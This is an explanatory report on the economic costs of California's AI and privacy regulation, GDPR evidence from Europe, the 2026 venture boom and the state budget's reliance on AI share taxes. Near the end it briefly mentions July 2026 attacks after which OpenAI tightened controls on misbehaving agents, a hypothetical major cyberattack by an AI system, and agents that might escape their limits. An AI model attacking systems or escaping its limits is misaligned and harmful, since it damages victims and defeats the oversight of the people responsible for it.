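California's overall growth doesn't show how much regulation cost. The state's output rose from about $3.1 trillion in 2018, as implied by the 1.8 percent figure, to $4.25 trillion in 2025. A one-time cost of $55 billion, or much less, would be hard to detect in a period that also included a pandemic and high inflation.

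### The rules on automated decisions, audits and risk assessments

The privacy agency commissioned a forecast for the rules it proposed in 2024. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated the direct cost at $3.5 billion in the first year. In a critique, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, broke this down into $2.1 billion for cybersecurity audits, $0.8 billion for the rules on automated decisions, $0.4 billion for changes to existing regulations and $0.2 billion for risk assessments.

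The economists then put these costs into a model of the whole state economy that simulates how companies, workers and investors respond when costs change. The model projected 98,000 fewer full-time jobs and $27 billion (about 0.6 percent) less state output in the first year. The drop in output is much larger than the $3.5 billion that businesses would pay directly because investors in the model respond to lower profits by cutting investment by $31 billion.

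The model's losses shrink in later years and then become gains, because the economists assumed that better security would reduce cybercrime. The California Department of Finance (2024), which reviewed the forecast, summarized these savings as $1.5 billion in the first year and an average of $18.6 billion a year.

The forecast's costs and savings are both open to challenge. CalChamber objected that the direct costs cover only wages and payments to contractors, and leave out the cost of changes in what businesses and consumers do. The savings look too high, since at the annual average they would total $186 billion over ten years, against less than $10 billion in compliance costs. If audits saved this much, many companies would already buy them, unless most of the savings went to their customers. Research on breach notification laws also gives reason for doubt, since even the most favorable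 estimates put the resulting drop in identity theft at only about 10 percent.

When California's privacy regulator narrowed its rules in 2025, its estimate of ten-year compliance costs fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The estimate fell mainly because the rules covered fewer systems and businesses, so some of the expected benefits presumably disappeared too. Many of the duties begin in 2027 or later, so it is too early to compare the forecast with results.

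### What happened to startups and apps in Europe

The best evidence on how privacy rules affect innovation comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It applies to nearly every organization that processes the personal data of people in the EU, whatever its size. Roland-Holst and colleagues report that, before the law passed, European officials estimated it would cost an average business about €5,700 a year.

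The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared how venture capital deals for European and American technology startups changed after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The first version of their paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), found 17.6 percent fewer deals a week in Europe than the American trend would have predicted, and the average deal was 39.6 percent smaller. The method removes trends common to both places, but not events that affected only one of them, such as a stronger boom in the United States. It also covers only the first months, when investors knew least about how officials would enforce the law.

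Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They found that the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. Google was also tightening its own rules for apps during these years, so the law may not explain every departure.

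The law also affected competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors soon after the law took effect. The sites tended to drop smaller suppliers and keep Google, so the market became about 17 percent more concentrated. The number of suppliers had recovered by the end of 2018.

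A modest average cost could drive out so many apps because much of it was fixed. A compliance cost of €5,700 is more than an app earning €5,000 a year can pay, but it is negligible for a company earning €500 million.

### Whether the European findings apply to California's AI laws

SB 53 reverses this pattern because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If such a developer spent $2 million a year on its safety framework, reports and staff training, that would be less than 0.4 percent of its revenue. Some of this work is not new, since leading developers published safety documents before the law required them. No company of that size would close over such a cost, and the law gives large companies no advantage over small ones.

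The finding on venture capital may be more relevant to SB 53 than the one on apps. Investors who expect stricter rules later may pay less for a startup now, even if current law exempts it. SB 53 could have this effect if investors saw it as the first step toward licensing or shutdown orders. But the European study measured the response to a law that startups had to obey immediately, so the size of its estimate is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a law that startups might face in several years.

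The app study is more relevant to SB 1119, the 2026 law on companion chatbots, which exempts small operators only from the early audits. An independent developer who runs a chatbot as a side project would have to check ages, assess risks and build parental controls, and might shut it down instead. Some of the chatbots that disappeared would be ones legislators wanted gone, but others would be harmless.

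### The warnings about SB 1047 and SB 53

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Other technology companies made the same prediction. Wiener replied that moving would not exempt them, because the bill covered any company that did business in the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested.

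SB 53 became law after a milder dispute, mostly about its details. In his September 2026 order, published by the California Governor's Office, Newsom wrote that this law and others prove that "innovation and economic growth are fully compatible with appropriate guardrails".

No leading AI developer is known to have moved its headquarters out of California because of SB 53. The best-known departures have had other causes. When Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that X and SpaceX would move to Texas, he cited a California law on what schools must tell parents about their children's gender identity. Some very wealthy residents left over a proposed billionaire tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax or not, California still dominates venture funding* (2026). In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had told Attorney General Rob Bonta that the company would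 not threaten to leave if the state sued it, which Bonta did 13 months later.

### The boom of 2026

Investment figures are the strongest evidence against the warnings. California companies had raised $366 billion in venture capital by late August 2026, according to PitchBook data reported in the Los Angeles Times. That was nearly twice the state's previous full-year record, according to the National Law Review's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* (2026). It was more than the $320 billion that the National Venture Capital Association's *NVCA Releases 2026 Yearbook* (2026) reported for the whole country in 2025.

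The Los Angeles Times put California's share of the national total at around 90 percent, but other figures from the same data suggest that 75 to 85 percent is more likely. The same article put California at three times all the other states combined, which would be 75 percent. Startups across the country raised more than $400 billion in the first half of the year, and California's total in early July was about $335 billion, or at most 84 percent. The $366 billion covers all industries, though 86 cents of every dollar went to AI companies.

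From April to June, 1,087 California companies raised $108.8 billion, and three of them raised 75 percent of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire exodus?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI received half of the total. The other 1,084 companies shared about $27 billion, an average of $25 million each. The total therefore mostly reflects what investors think of a few companies. Much of the money pays for chips and data centers, many of them in other states.

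California's economy grew 5 percent in 2025, a figure that probably includes inflation. SB 53 was not yet in force that year, so this growth cannot be evidence about the law's effects.

Employment did not grow with investment. In December 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, described statewide employment as "essentially flat". PBS SoCal's *CA's AI Boom Fuels Tax Revenue But Tech Jobs Continue to Fall* reported rising unemployment and little job growth from AI. SB 53 cannot explain this weakness either, since the weakness began before the law took effect.

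### Why the boom does not show that SB 53 was harmless

Measuring the cost of SB 53 requires knowing how California would have done without it. Economists usually estimate this from a similar place without the law, as in the European study of venture capital. That is difficult here because no other state has a comparable group of AI companies. New York, the second-ranked state for venture capital, passed a similar law, and SB 53 can apply to developers based elsewhere.

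California also started with advantages that a modest law would not remove. Engineers, companies and investors gather in the San Francisco area to be near one another. A company that left would lose access to this network, so it would tolerate a fairly expensive rule before moving. This explains why companies have stayed, but it also means that a harmful law might do its damage slowly, with new laboratories opening elsewhere while the old ones stayed.

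The investment boom is worldwide and began years before SB 53. It would have brought record sums to California under almost any state law, so a loss caused by SB 53 could go unnoticed. If the law had reduced investment by 2 percent, California would have raised about $7 billion less, and the total would still have been a record.

The law was also less than eight months old when PitchBook's August figures came out, and it requires little of companies. Evidence from the first year can show that publishing safety documents did not cause an exodus, but it is little help in predicting the effects of the November 2026 proposals for binding standards and shutdown orders, which would cost companies much more.

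Developers' smaller decisions would be better evidence of whether SB 53 is harming California. If it were, developers might release models later there than in other countries, hire a growing share of their researchers elsewhere, or keep a model's training just below 10^26 operations. The last would be hard to interpret, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power a developer needs.

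### A state budget that depends on AI shares

Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares, which they receive in installments. California taxes each installment as ordinary income, at the shares' market price on the day the employee receives them. The employer usually sells some of the shares and sends the cash to the tax authorities. An engineer who receives 1,000 shares priced at $200 has $200,000 of taxable income, and the employer withholds roughly $20,000 of it for the state. If the price falls to $100, the state gets half as much from the same number of shares.

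California collected about $10 billion in income tax from share awards at large technology companies in 2025, or 10 percent of the income tax that employers withheld, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. That proportion was 13 percent in 2026, up from about 5 percent in 2021, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic IPO delivers US$1 billion income tax boost to California* (2026). Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 brought the state another $1 billion.

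Investors who sell shares at a profit also pay income tax. Their gains equaled 8 percent of personal income in 2025. The California Department of Finance's *May Revision* found that level in only three other periods in 30 years, all of them booms. The richest 1 percent of residents pay nearly half of the state's income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025).

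The AI boom has improved the state's finances in the short term. In May 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office raised its forecast of tax revenue by $25 billion, almost entirely because of AI and the stock market. The state could freely spend only about $12 billion of that, because its constitution reserves roughly half of each extra dollar, mainly for schools. Newsom used AI revenue in his last budget to delay large cuts to healthcare, especially for undocumented immigrants, according to CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026). Those cuts take effect in 2027 unless the next governor, Xavier Becerra, finds other money.

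The Legislative Analyst's Office's latest forecast, *The 2027-28 Budget* (18 November 2026), expects a deficit of $2 billion in the 2027–28 fiscal year and about $15 billion the year after. If the stock market peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes during 2027, the annual deficit would reach about $35 billion, and the state's savings would not cover it. The office thinks the boom looks like a speculative bubble. It warns that AI revenue has "masked" a permanent gap between what the state collects and what it has promised to spend.

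By a rough calculation, a market crash could cost California about $43 billion a year in income tax. Ten billion dollars is 10 percent of withholding, so total withholding is about $100 billion. Withholding provides about 70 percent of income tax, which therefore brings in about $143 billion a year. Past market crashes cut income tax by 30 percent for three years, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). If required school spending fell by half the lost revenue, the remaining gap would be about $21 billion, close to the $20 billion difference between the office's normal and crash forecasts for 2028–29.

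### Why this could make the state reluctant to regulate

California's "stake in the health of the artificial intelligence industry" (CalMatters, 2026) has grown with its tax revenue from technology. Strict rules could lower the share prices of the companies that finance the budget, which would reduce tax receipts within months. The benefit of preventing a disaster would not appear in any accounts, and many of the people protected would live in other states and pay no California tax.

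If a mandatory safety standard or a shutdown order caused California technology shares to fall by 10 percent for a year, the state would lose about $1.3 billion in tax withheld on share awards. That tax makes up 13 percent of roughly $100 billion in withholding, or about $13 billion. The loss would equal nearly two-thirds of the deficit forecast for 2027–28, before counting lower tax revenue from investment profits. Legislators would then have to cut a service or raise a tax.

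The Legislative Analyst's Office raised a similar possibility in its January 2026 review of the proposed ballot initiative for a state AI safety commission. It noted that companies might change their research or investment in California, which would affect tax revenue if it reduced profits or jobs, but called the outcome uncertain. The initiative would also have charged companies up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue a year to fund the commission. A company with $2 billion in California revenue would have owed up to $10 million a year, far more than SB 53 probably costs it.

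California's recent decisions suggest that the state is willing to act. In the autumn of 2026 Newsom signed the chatbot and auditing laws and asked for advice on a kill switch. Bonta sued OpenAI two days before the budget forecast came out. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the suit as a direct challenge to an industry that has been an enormous economic benefit to the state. But Bonta does not write the budget, Newsom leaves office in January, and most of the laws cost the companies little. Becerra will face greater pressure, since he has promised a shutdown power and will present his first budget the month he takes office.

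The California budget's reliance on a few companies is also an argument for regulation. If a serious AI incident frightened investors, the state would lose the same revenue it had hoped to protect, so it has more reason than other states to make sure that these companies are well run.

### The cost of incidents and the value of trust

Compliance costs are worth paying only if the rules prevent larger losses. Nobody can estimate those losses well for frontier AI, because the worst incidents have not happened. It is easier to calculate how effective a law would have to be to justify its cost. Suppose five large developers each spent $10 million a year on compliance, or $50 million in total, and a major cyberattack by an AI system would cause $10 billion in damage. The law would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such an attack by half a percentage point a year. SB 53 might not achieve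 even that, because it mainly requires documents, but a law with a modest effect can be worthwhile when the potential harm is large enough.

The July 2026 attacks were much smaller, and their full cost is not public. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems. OpenAI said it was strengthening the controls on its agents, further isolating its test environments, and "investing significantly more" so that it could intervene faster when a model misbehaves. Companies therefore have some reason to be careful even without a new law, but they bear only part of the cost of an incident, and SB 53 gives the victims no right to sue.

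Supporters of regulation also argue that rules help an industry grow by building trust. Behnke and colleagues similarly argued that stronger privacy protection would improve the investment climate. The evidence from consumers is mixed. In a 2015 survey that Roland-Holst and colleagues cite, only 7 percent of people were confident that their records would remain private, yet most people kept using free services that collect their data. Internet companies grew despite this distrust.

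The argument is stronger for business customers. A hospital or bank that wants to use an AI agent cannot easily test whether the agent might escape its limits, and it would be liable to its patients or customers if something went wrong. An independent audit could persuade such a buyer to go ahead. SB 53 offers little help because it requires no outside audit and keeps incident reports secret. The voluntary audits under SB 813 could do more once the state publishes its criteria for approving auditors, due by 1 May 2027.
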